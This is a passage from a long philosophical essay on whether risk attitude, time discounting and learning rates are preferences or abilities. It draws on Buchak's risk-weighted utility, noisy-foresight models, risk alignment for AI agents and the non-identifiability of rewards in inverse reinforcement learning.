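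Khaw and colleagues tested the idea on 20 students at Columbia University. In several hundred trials, each student chose between a sure sum and a 58 per cent chance of a larger one. The sure sums ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the researchers used awkward figures to discourage exact arithmetic. As the formula predicts, how often the students gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the two sums, except for a slight departure at the largest stake. The researchers' model also fitted the choices better than models that add random error to a curved utility function. Students who chose more erratically were also more cautious, and when another team repeated the experiment, both traits were associated with a poorer sense of number on a separate test.

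The same error should make people take risks to avoid losses. If a possible loss of $100 seems less than two and a half times as bad as a sure loss of $40, risking it looks better than it is. Kahneman and Tversky found that people do tend to gamble when all the outcomes are losses. People with a general preference for safety would have accepted the sure loss.

The explanation is most convincing for quick decisions about small sums. Khaw and colleagues accept that the curved utility of wealth may also affect choices about larger gambles, and they cite an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people became more cautious when the real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars. In a follow-up, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people how much they would pay for lotteries and attributed the effect of the stakes to noise too. But a rough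 sense of number does not explain why someone who works out with pencil and paper that the coin flip averages $50 would still take the $40.

### A limited supply of empathy

Blurred foresight is not the only limit that could produce impatience. Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, describe an agent that knows exactly what the future holds and finds it hard to care. For each future date t the agent chooses a weight w(t) between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its empathy with the self who will be alive then. Empathy takes mental effort. If u(t) is the utility of what that self will receive and c(w(t), t) is the effort, the agent chooses the weights that maximise

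Σ [w(t)u(t) − c(w(t), t)],

provided that the total effort does not exceed a fixed capacity K.

Suppose there is only one future reward, the effort is aw² for some constant a, and the reward is large enough for the agent to use all its capacity, K. Then w = √(K/a). Both the original and the copy can easily foresee a reward thirty days away, but the original gives it a weight of 0.77 and the copy gives it 0.4. The copy would therefore need only about 27 per cent of the original's K.

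A fixed capacity for empathy also means that empathy used on one future reward leaves less for others. An agent may prefer $300 in two periods to $100 now. If we add $200 in one period to both options, the agent may switch to the $100, because the $200 leaves less empathy for the $300. An agent with a fixed discount rate would never do this. Noor and Takeoka offer this effect as a reason why people may save more as they grow older, since they have fewer future selves to provide for.

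It is unclear whether K limits the agent's ability or how much it cares. Noor and Takeoka write that their agent has "a difficulty in caring about the future", which could mean either. If empathy took no effort, the agent would give every date a weight of 1, so one could say that it is trying to be patient but can't manage it. But if Gabaix and Laibson's agent found out how much good the $100 would have done, it would admit that it had chosen badly by its own standard. Noor and Takeoka's agent need not admit this, because it knew what the $100 would do and ranked the payments correctly given how much it cared about the future.

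A small K is therefore a handicap only to someone with a further aim that it frustrates. A nurse at the end of a long shift may feel less for her fortieth patient than for her first, but she believes they matter equally and follows a checklist so that her tiredness won't affect their care. Similarly, the copy still plans to save for old age. In experiments that Noor and Takeoka cite, people saved more after seeing computer-generated pictures of their older selves. If the copy sought out such pictures to help it keep to that plan, its weak empathy would be a failing by its own standards. If it saw no reason to look at them, we would have to conclude that it cares less about its later years than its stated plans suggest.

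### Intelligence, patience and risk

If the parameters measure ability, they should correlate with other abilities. In a study published in 2010, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues gave about 1,000 German adults cognitive tests and real choices about delayed and risky payments. Those with higher scores were more patient and more willing to take risks. Gabaix and Laibson list several other studies in which people with higher IQ scores discount the future less.

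Such correlations have other explanations. Ahmed notes that money received today can earn interest, so a choice between dated payments is partly a financial question. Someone who compares the experimenter's offer with what a bank pays will wait for the $100, even if they are impatient for pleasures, and people who do well on tests may be more likely to make that comparison. Intelligence could also change what people want, for instance by leading them into long careers in which the future becomes more interesting.

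In tests of risk attitude, mistakes can also look like caution. Suppose people make ten choices between a coin flip for $100 and a sure sum, which is below $50 in eight of the choices and above $50 in two. Someone who is neutral about risk and makes no errors takes the sure sum twice, while someone who chooses at random takes it about five times and so appears cautious. If eight of the sure sums are above $50 instead, the risk-neutral person takes the sure sum eight times, and the random chooser, still taking it about five times, appears bold. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2016), Ola Andersson and colleagues gave lists that differed in this way to a large sample of Danish adults. By changing the list, they could make caution go with either low or high cognitive test scores. They concluded that cognitive ability was related to the number of random choices, not to attitudes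 to risk.

This weakens the evidence that caution is a lack of ability, but it also means that a number economists report as someone's preference may partly measure carelessness. We can't correct for this by assuming that the person who gambles less is more cautious. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) discusses a result by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester about models in which people compare two utilities with some random error. In these models, the more cautious of two people can choose the riskier option more often, because greater caution can bring the two utilities closer together, and the error then determines the choice more often.

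The Danish result doesn't directly refute Khaw and colleagues' theory, in which people misperceive magnitudes before they compare the options, and these errors produce a bias in a definite direction. But the result does mean that any correlation between erratic choice and measured caution needs checking against the list of choices that produced it.

### Whether noise is the actual cause

Gabaix and Laibson show that a patient agent with noisy foresight can behave like an impatient one. It doesn't follow that people who seem impatient are patient agents with noisy foresight. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an economist who mistook their agent for a true discounter would find a discount function that fit its choices perfectly. An economist could also mistake a true hyperbolic discounter for a patient agent with poor foresight, and never discover the error from the choices.

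The numbers are also less natural than they look. With a k of 0.05, noise has the same variance as the prior after only twenty days, so the copy's impression of what $100 will do for it in three weeks is no more informative than its general experience of rewards. That is plausible for a new job or a foreign holiday, but most people know fairly well what $100 will buy next month. The prior average also has to be close to zero. If the copy expected a typical reward to be worth $50, it would value the later payment at $70 and wait for it. Gabaix and Laibson defend zero by arguing that good and bad events are both common, and that even a pleasant event uses up time and money that could have gone elsewhere. But those reasons don't obviously apply to a cash payment in an experiment.

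They propose to separate the two explanations by watching people learn. Better information should make a poor forecaster more patient but leave the discount rate unchanged in someone who simply values the future less. This is a sensible test, similar to the one that distinguished Bob's caution from a misreading of the odds. But teaching people about the future may also change what they want. Someone who spends an hour picturing her retirement learns what it will be like, and she may also come to care about it more. If she then saves more, her savings can't show us whether the cause was what she learned or a change in how much she cares.

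Experimenters have tried to avoid this problem with tasks that keep the arithmetic of a gamble or a delayed payment but remove the risk or the delay. We could explain the offer thoroughly to the copy, give it time to think and let it live through the thirty days several times. If it then began to wait for the $100, poor foresight would be the natural explanation for its earlier choices. If it knew precisely what the $100 would do for it and still took the $60 every time, noise in its forecasts could no longer explain the choice.

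## The view that they are a person's way of pursuing ends

Two neighbouring farmers know that wet and dry years are equally likely, and each values every additional sack of grain as much as the last. One sows a hardy crop that yields 50 sacks in any year. The other sows a crop that yields 120 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one. Both have calculated correctly, and neither likes or dislikes gambling for its own sake. They seem to want the same thing and to be equally good at getting it, but they pursue it differently.

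In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak develops a formal theory of this difference. She takes decision theory to describe how a rational person matches means to ends. In the standard theory, the person settles how much they want each outcome and how likely each act is to produce it. Buchak argues that they must also decide how much risk of a worse outcome to accept for a chance of a better one, as when one act guarantees something fairly good and another offers a chance of something much better. The standard theory requires everyone to judge an act by the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Buchak thinks rational people can differ in how much risk they accept, as they can in their tastes.

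### Alice, Bob and the price of caution

Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to spend money on, so a second $50 would do her little good. Bob, like the Bob in Stefánsson and Bradley's example, gets as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing.

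Expected utility theory has to represent both of them with a curved utility function, which is accurate for Alice but not for Bob. Rabin pointed out that such a curve also has absurd consequences for large bets. Suppose a woman turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, no matter how much money she has.

If the curve fully explains her refusal, the $110 she might win is worth less to her than the $100 she might lose. After a win, a further dollar is therefore worth at most ten elevenths of what it would be worth after a loss, when she would be $210 poorer. Since she refuses at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall by at least an eleventh each time she gains another $210. By the time she is $21,000 richer, a further dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. If we add up these shrinking values, even an infinite prize is worth no more to her than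 $2,310 would be if every dollar of it were worth as much as her next one. Meanwhile, each dollar she loses matters more to her than the one before, so there must be some loss that she wouldn't risk for any prize. Rabin's more careful calculation shows that a loss of $1,000 is large enough.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks this is less damaging than it looks when applied to one person at one time. The premise then means that she now judges the small bet a bad one even for a version of herself who is $100,000 richer. Armendt might refuse the bet at his present wealth but would take it if he were that much richer. He is right that few people's preferences clearly satisfy the premise, but a gently curved utility function has trouble explaining even caution at a person's present wealth. The square root used earlier for the second copy was applied only to its winnings, as though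 it owned nothing else. If we apply it to the total wealth of someone with $10,000 in the bank, the coin flip for $100 is worth $49.94, so close to the average payoff of $50 that almost no caution remains.

### The risk function

Buchak's alternative is easiest to state for a gamble with two outcomes. Let x₁ be the worse outcome, x₂ the better one and p the probability of the better one. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

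u(x₁) + r(p) [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The person starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds the possible gain multiplied by a weight r(p), where r is the risk function. It is 0 when the better outcome is impossible and 1 when it is certain, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Someone who considers only the worst case has an r of 0 for every probability below 1, and someone who considers only the best case has an r of 1 for every probability above 0.

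Buchak's main example is r(p) = p². Here, raising the chance of the better outcome from zero to 10 per cent adds 0.01 to its weight, while raising it from 90 per cent to certainty adds 0.19. Because the last step to certainty adds so much weight, the function can accommodate the Allais choices, in which people give up a lot of expected money to eliminate a small risk. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the person, the coin flip for $100 is worth 0 + 0.25 × $100 = $25.

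The square-root utility function also gave $25, without a risk function. The two descriptions give the same value, p²X, to every gamble that offers a prize X with probability p and otherwise nothing, so an experimenter who offered only these gambles could not tell them apart. The values differ when the worse outcome is more than nothing.

| Gamble | Risk function p², even value for money | Square-root utility, ordinary expected utility |
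|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Coin flip for $100 or nothing | $25 | $25 |
| Coin flip for $150 or $50 | $75 | about $93 |
| Coin flip for $1,100 or $1,000 | $1,025 | about $1,049 |

If the person's caution comes from the risk function, adding $50 to both outcomes adds exactly $50 to the value of the gamble. If it comes from the utility curve, the same addition makes the person less cautious, because the curve is straighter at higher amounts. We could therefore offer the cautious copy a choice between a sure $80 and a coin flip for $150 or $50. It will take the $80 if its caution lies in a risk function of this shape, and gamble if it lies in a square-root utility for money. A real person's caution may come from both, and then one such choice won't be enough to separate them. But Buchak proves that someone's preferences among all possible gambles,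 if they satisfy her axioms, determine the probabilities, the risk function and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, the utilities.

This separates a person's caution from their desire for money, but caution could still be a desire about chances, as Stefánsson and Bradley hold. Buchak distinguishes beliefs from desires as they do, but concludes that the risk function is neither. Bob doesn't expect things to go badly, and he doesn't wish for a world with less risk. His risk function measures how he "structures the realization of his aims". Cautious people buy insurance, but this doesn't settle the question, because anyone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome will pay to improve it, whether or not they care about risk for its own sake.

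### Objections to a single strategy

Strategies usually suit particular occasions, whereas Buchak's theory gives each person one risk function for all their choices. Armendt asks us to compare a small bet, in which a person might win or lose something like the pleasure of an unexpected $100, with a bet in which losing means something like a slow death by torture. The utilities already reflect how bad the torture is, so the question is whether the person must also weight the probabilities in the same way in both bets. Armendt compares this requirement to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, as long as they do so in the same way on every road.

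Kahneman and Tversky found that people who are cautious about gains also tend to gamble to avoid losses. But a person with r(p) = p² who values each dollar equally would accept a sure loss of $490 rather than face an even chance of losing $1,000, because the gamble is as bad for them as losing $750. Armendt doesn't defend every such reversal, since redescribing the same problem can produce one, but he thinks it may be reasonable for a strategy to depend on its starting point. If he is right, a single number in a brain could at most fix someone's general temperament, and their strategy on a given day would also depend on the circumstances.

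Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that Buchak's theory applies only when we specify outcomes in full, and that it then does not easily explain the Allais choices it was meant to explain. A person who is sure of $1 million is still unsure of their health, their marriage and what they will do with the money, so nobody chooses between a gamble and real certainty.

There is also a practical drawback. *Risk and Rationality* (Briggs 2015), a review of Buchak's book of that name, discusses choosers who foresee how new information will change their preferences and so may pay not to receive it. For instance, someone who prefers the sure million in the first Allais problem might not want to hear that her ticket is among the first eleven, because she would then gamble. Buchak allows that she could instead settle on a plan at the start and keep to it. But keeping to a plan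 she would later like to drop takes self-control, so a cautious person may need an ability that someone who goes by the average does not.

An argument by Richard Pettigrew would make caution a defect of ability. In his example, one bet pays 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if the same toss lands tails. A person with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25, although the two together are certain to pay 100. If these values are estimates of what the bets will pay, they are poor ones, because their squared errors add up to 6,250 whichever way the coin lands, compared with 5,000 for someone who values each bet at 50. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, points out that this doesn't mean the cautious person will ever choose an act that turns out worse however the coin lands. The 25 also doesn't have to be an estimate, since Bob can correctly say that a bet pays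 50 on average and still refuse to give up a sure 30 for it.

### Pettigrew's redescription

Pettigrew also argues that the orthodox theory can cover all the preferences that Buchak's theory allows, if we describe outcomes more fully. For example, a person may value $100 received as a certain gift differently from $100 won on a coin flip. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* sets out the argument and multiplies the utility that an outcome would have if it were certain by a factor that depends on the gamble. With two outcomes, the factor is r(p)/p for the better one and (1 − r(p))/(1 − p) for the worse.

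For a coin flip and r(p) = p², the factors are 0.5 and 1.5. Winning $100 then counts as $50, winning nothing counts as $0, and the ordinary average is $25, as Buchak's formula requires. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* also offers a psychological reading of the factors. Someone who wins by luck knows how easily she could have missed the prize, while someone who gets the worst outcome at least had a chance of more. If this description is right, a copy with a new risk function has new desires about outcomes.

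Buchak had two objections to redescribing outcomes in general. The first was that if we may treat every outcome of every act as unique and give it any utility, we can attribute almost any beliefs and desires to anyone. Pettigrew's rule avoids this, as Buchak concedes, because it ties the utility of each redescribed outcome to that of a sure outcome. Her second objection was that ends are outcomes and acts are means, so assigning a utility to an outcome-reached-by-an-act confuses the two. Pettigrew replies, borrowing from the moral philosopher Bernard Williams, that it can be reasonable to think a death worse if one caused it oneself, so how an outcome comes about can be part of what a person cares about.

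Her remaining objection is that, under Pettigrew's rule, which outcome is better depends on where we put the zero for utility, and that choice is arbitrary. In the coin flip for $150 or $50, if we put the zero at no gain or loss, both outcomes count as $75, so the winner is no better off than the loser. If we put the zero at a loss of $50, the two outcomes have utilities of 200 and 100 before the adjustment and 100 and 150 after it, so losing is better than winning. If we put it at a gain of $50, they have utilities of 100 and 0, which become 50 and 0, so winning is better. The person's choices among gambles are the same in all three cases. Buchak concludes that the new utility is "a muddle" of two attitudes.

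These numbers don't show whether a person would rather win or lose, so it is hard to see how they could measure what anyone wants. This objection doesn't affect Stefánsson and Bradley, who attach the desire to the chance itself and leave the value of the prize unchanged. Philosophers also disagree about how finely to describe outcomes. John Broome proposed that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees, because someone might irrationally prefer one of them anyway. Podgorski's Garfield is such a person. He has a horror of pain on Mondays, so any theory of what he wants should distinguish it from pain on other days.

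### Courage, patience and self-control

Moral philosophers recognise a similar category among character traits. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, calls courage and self-control executive virtues, because they have few objectives of their own and help people achieve others. A brave person need not care about the good of others, as a generous person does, but may care about almost anything, and people can put courage to bad use. Pears, in *Aristotle's Analysis of Courage*, says that courage serves further goals that vary from case to case, such as winning a battle or keeping a secret, and contrasts it with temperance in this respect. In 1984 Robert C. Roberts similarly distinguished virtues that supply motives, such as honesty and compassion, from the "virtues of will power", such as courage and patience.

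Williams also denies that executive virtues are mere skills. A good pianist who has no desire to play is still a good pianist. But we wouldn't call a man brave if he could face danger for the things he cared about and never did. Risk attitude is like courage in this respect. A chess player can deliberately play below her strength, but a person choosing between a gamble and a sure sum can't set aside their attitude to risk, because either choice gives some weight to the possible gain.

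The comparison has limits, because a coward typically fails by his own standards. He wants to save the child from the fire, and his fear prevents him. Nothing prevents Buchak's Bob from acting, and he would choose the same way after calm, careful calculation. If he refused good bets out of a dread that he wished he could overcome, he would lack something like courage. A copy that had acquired such a dread would have the original's values but be worse at acting on them, whereas a copy that had acquired only Bob's risk function would not see itself as failing in this way.

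Patience is harder to place because the word covers two things. It can mean bearing a wait well once one has decided to wait, which is plainly executive. It can also mean having a low discount rate, and the discount rate determines whether the later reward is worth waiting for. The exponential copy never preferred $100 in thirty days to $60 today, so it did not decide to wait and then fail to hold out. The hyperbolic copy did prefer the $100 when both payments were far away, and its switch to the $60 as that payment gets close looks much more like such a failure.

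Even waiting well takes more than one trait. Chislenko, in *Virtues of Willpower*, separates willpower, the ability to resist desires that conflict with one's decisions, from the disposition to use it, and counts only the disposition as a virtue. He also describes Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have two marshmallows if they resisted eating one for twenty minutes. Those who looked away or sang did far better than those who relied on willpower. So a copy might fail to wait because it had less willpower, because it was no longer disposed to use the willpower it had, or because it had forgotten that looking away helps. Only the second would be a loss of executive virtue, since the first and third are losses of ability.

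The discount rate itself arguably fits this category less well than risk attitude does. Only one outcome of a gamble will happen. Two people who win the same $100 on a coin flip have the same $100, however differently they regarded the flip beforehand. Their attitudes to risk can therefore concern how they pursue money without concerning what they finally get. But rewards at different dates can all happen, and a discount rate determines how much each one counts. The sister who sees the film on opening night from a bad seat has a different week from the sister who waits. If both know exactly what they will get and when, it is natural to say that they want different things.

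Taking $60 now instead of $100 later is a poor strategy for getting as much as possible over a lifetime, unless the later payment might fail to arrive. Suppose it has a 75 per cent chance of arriving, and two people have no time preference. The first goes by the average, values the promise at $75 and waits. The second has r(p) = p², values it at $56.25 and takes the $60. The second person looks impatient but is only cautious. Some everyday impatience may therefore be a way of pursuing ends, but the copy's is not, because we stipulated that its payment was certain. A learning rate fits this view least well, because it governs how people form expectations, and Buchak's theory keeps those separate from the strategy for acting on them.

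### Acting on someone else's behalf

We can test the theory by asking what a representative has to copy from the person who delegates to it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask this about AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks for a user with little supervision. In one example, Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner. Both think a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one, and that they have an even chance of getting a table there. Nate tries for the fashionable one, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds would have to make the same choice for both, so it would choose wrongly for one of them.

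Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A proxy represents its user, as an assistant does when it answers emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, and it should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developers can set its attitude to risk or offer a choice of settings. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this choice to the menu of funds that a broker offers ordinary investors. In one such menu, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a worst loss along the way of 14 per cent, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44 per cent. Experts leave out any portfolio they consider unreasonable, such as one made up entirely of stocks, and the investor picks from the rest.

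The kind of agent we should want depends partly on whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly stakes their retirement savings on a very risky bet. The bet pays off, and the client ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If caution is only a strategy for getting money, they suggest, the client has lost nothing of value, and an agent need not share its user's caution. If the client dislikes the risk itself, the adviser has deprived them of something they value, even though the bet paid off.

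One objection to the strategic view concerns two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt only one. According to the objection, Pat must therefore mind the airport less or the missed flight more. Buchak's formula shows that this doesn't follow, because Pat may give more weight to the worst outcome, just as two people can value $100 equally and disagree about a coin flip to win it.

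But the strategic view leaves an adviser less freedom than Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest. On Buchak's theory, how good a bet is as a means to the client's ends depends on the client's own risk function, and within the limits of reason no other function serves those ends better. An adviser who ignores the client's caution is therefore not correcting a mistake in arithmetic. The lucky adviser left the client with everything they wanted but chose a means that was worse by the client's risk function, the only standard that applied. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that, on either view, respect for autonomy may be a reason to defer to users.

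An agent can thus have all of a person's ends and skills and still represent the person badly. Suppose the original sends the cautious copy to settle a dispute, and the other side offers either $40 or a coin flip for $100. The copy takes the $40 where the original would have chosen the flip, even though the copy wants the money just as much and knows that the flip is worth $50 on average.

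## The view that no fact separates wants from abilities

Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call his last bet or fold. Her full house loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting as if he had a very good hand. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. These aims are opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call because she judges the odds differently in each case.

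Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) use this hand as an illustration in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If Alice were human, we would watch her play a few more hands, especially ones in which she knew Bob's cards. But their theorems concern an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching more hands would add nothing.

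### Planners and rewards

An agent's policy is a complete description of what it would do. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants to take it. The planner is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including foresight, bad habits and mistakes. Formally, it is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) is the agent's policy.

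At least two such pairs fit the behavior of the copy that takes the $60. In one, the reward falls steeply with delay and the planner makes no mistakes. In the other, delay makes no difference to the reward, but the planner gives too little weight to whatever comes late. Someone who thinks impatience is a value will choose the first pair, and someone who thinks it is poor foresight will choose the second.

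Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy under some planner. For example, we can define a planner that returns the copy's actual policy whatever reward function we put in. If we put in a reward function that values only owning teaspoons, the planner still returns a policy of taking the $60, planning to save for old age and never buying a teaspoon. On this account, the copy wants only teaspoons but is very bad at getting them. The same construction works for any reward function and any policy, which completes the proof.

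An assistant given only the copy's behaviour therefore could not serve it safely. Whatever the assistant did, some reward function that fits that behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Choosing the simplest pair that fits, as scientists do with theories, might rule out the teaspoon story, which sounds needlessly complicated, but it may not rule out other absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they give three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be.

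| Reward function | Planner | What the pair implies about the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Returns the copy's policy whatever the reward | It wants nothing and acts by rote |
| 1 for whatever the copy in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | It wants to do exactly what it does and never errs |
| −1 for whatever the copy in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | It hates everything it does and always errs |

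A program for any of these pairs needs only the copy's policy and a few extra lines. No other planner and reward function that fit the policy can have a much shorter program, because we can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair is longer because it must also record which of the copy's habits are mistakes and how serious each one is. In a well-known experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A policy includes the prices people pay, but a sensible pair must also include how much of each price is due to bias.

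This part of the argument is open to doubt. A sensible pair may be long and still be the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they contain the person's policy, and the shortest way to write down that policy would be to start from the sensible pair. Similarly, we could divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in silly ways, for example with a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws.

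Another result avoids this difficulty. Any sensible pair of planner and rewards can be changed into a second pair by reversing the sign of every reward and adding an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs back before it starts. The second pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. If the first pair describes a mother who loves her children and looks after them fairly well, the second describes one who wishes them harm and is very bad at causing it. Simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one description to the other.

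Yet everyone prefers the first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. But people don't share all of these assumptions. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais choices in 1974, their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

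Researchers can sometimes make an assumption that nobody would dispute. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods for estimating people's planners from tasks in which their goals are already known. One of these methods measures drivers' skill by assuming that they don't want to hit obstacles. We have no equally safe assumption about how much a person should mind waiting thirty days.

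Armstrong and Mindermann also consider people whose behaviour someone else has altered with manipulative advertising, drugs or brain surgery. We can describe such a person as rationally pursuing new wants, or as having the old wants and a planner that no longer serves them. They think our intuitions strongly favour the second description. We can describe a copying error that raises k in the same two ways, but intuition helps less, because many people have a high k without any tampering.

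### A discount rate as a belief about danger

Some ordinary explanations of behaviour are hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent has no time preference but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance in each period of losing a promised reward for good. The reward survives t periods with probability 0.95^t, so the agent weights it by 0.95^t. An agent that has a discount factor of 0.95 and sees no risk of loss uses the same weights, and both value $100 ten periods away at about $60. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that two such agents put the same value on every fixed plan.

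They also explain a result that Peter Sozou published in 1998, which gives a similar account of hyperbolic weights. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which rewards are lost, so that a reward survives for a time t with probability e^(−λt). The agent doesn't know λ, but it thinks low values are more likely than high ones and gives each value the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k. Averaging the chance of survival over all values of λ gives

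∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt).

A simpler example shows why the later days of waiting matter less. Suppose half of all payers never default, while the rest have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting each day. The first day of waiting reduces the chance of payment by 5 per cent. The thirty-first reduces it by only 0.4 per cent, because a payer who has lasted thirty days is almost certainly one who never defaults.

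If this explains the copy's k of 0.05, the copy is perfectly patient but thinks the $100 has only a 40 per cent chance of arriving. The original, with a k of 0.01, puts the chance at 77 per cent. We stipulated that the payment is certain, but the copy's brain may still work as though it weren't. The same k could therefore come from impatience, noisy foresight or distrust.

Fedus and colleagues used the equivalence in the opposite direction. They trained a program to discount hyperbolically in a simulated world without danger. They compared its estimates with the undiscounted rewards it could expect in a world where each run had its own hidden risk of death. The program's discounting substituted for knowledge of the risk, and its estimates were nearly perfect. Their average squared error was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for programs that used a single exponential discount factor.

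However, a distrustful agent that learns will eventually behave differently from a true hyperbolic discounter. If both start with a k of 0.05 and can choose between $60 in thirty days and $100 in sixty, both at first prefer the $100. Thirty days later, the hyperbolic discounter switches to the $60. The distrustful agent has seen the offer stand for thirty days, so it lowers its estimate of the average daily risk from 0.05 to 0.02, values the $100 at $62.50 and waits for it. Sozou's explanation therefore doesn't cover people who change their minds as the day approaches, unless they fail to learn from the offer still standing. An agent that is sure the daily risk is exactly 5 per cent has nothing to learn, so this test can't distinguish it from an exponential discounter.

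### Wanting less and choosing less consistently

People don't always choose the option they value most. In a standard model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the option's value to the agent and β is the agent's sensitivity, or how consistently it picks the better option. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and computer scientists arrived at this rule from different starting points.

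Suppose a woman with a sensitivity of 1 values a concert 2 units more than an evening at home. By this rule, she goes to the concert 88 per cent of the time. If her sensitivity falls to 0.5, she goes 73 per cent of the time. But she would also go 73 per cent of the time if her sensitivity stayed at 1 and she valued the concert only 1 unit more. The formula contains only the product of β and Q, so her choices alone can't show whether her sensitivity or her preference for the concert has halved.

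Utility has no natural unit, so one could argue that wanting everything half as much means nothing and that only her consistency can have changed. But people sometimes say that they have lost their appetite for everything, and they don't mean that they have become careless. Rawat and Rust discuss a further possibility, which is that choices only look random to the observer. A perfect planner would almost never choose at random, so economists usually attribute apparent randomness to things that the person knows and the observer doesn't. For example, the woman may have stayed at home because of a headache that the observer didn't know about.

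The learning rate can be confused with sensitivity in a similar way. After one $10 payment from the new venture, the original expects $1 from it and the copy with the higher learning rate expects $5. If this copy has a fifth of the original's sensitivity, the two are equally likely to choose the venture over an option worth nothing. More data can distinguish the two, because after a second $10 payment they expect $1.90 and $7.50, which are no longer in a one-to-five ratio.

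### The gym membership

If an agent discounts hyperbolically, what it wants can also depend on when we ask. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has a reward of 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start the whole plan is worth

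−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

The agent buys the membership. It is then one step closer to the other two rewards, and exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

It now prefers to go home. An exponential discounter would never switch like this, because its ranking of exercising and going home does not change as time passes.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent with these rewards and weights. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, because it sticks to the preferences it had at the start. A naive agent buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership.

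If the naive agent's values are the ones it has when it pays the fee, it fails to carry them out. If they are the ones it has when it is about to exercise, it failed to predict what it would want. Without discounting, the rewards favour exercising by 13, but this assumes a k of zero, which the agent doesn't have at either time.

Skalse and Abate also prove a theorem about what we can learn from watching such an agent, assuming we have unlimited data and know exactly how it discounts and how random its choices are. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that several reward functions will fit the data even then, because we can shift reward between stages of a task without changing any of the agent's choices.

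For example, a walker who doesn't discount can stay at home for an immediate reward of 3, or climb to a summit two hours away, with a hut halfway. In one case, he gets a reward of 10 at the summit. In the other, he gets 5 at the hut and 5 at the summit, but loses the first 5 if he turns back. In both cases, the full climb is worth 10, and going on from the hut is worth 10 more than turning back, so he makes the same choices.

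Now suppose his discount factor becomes 0.5 per hour. If all the reward is at the summit, the climb is worth 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and he stays home. If half of it is at the hut, the climb is worth 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.75 and he goes.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every setting where a task must end within a fixed number of steps. If two ways of discounting give different weights to a reward one step away, then for any reward function there is another that leads to the same behaviour as the original under one way of discounting and different behaviour under the other.

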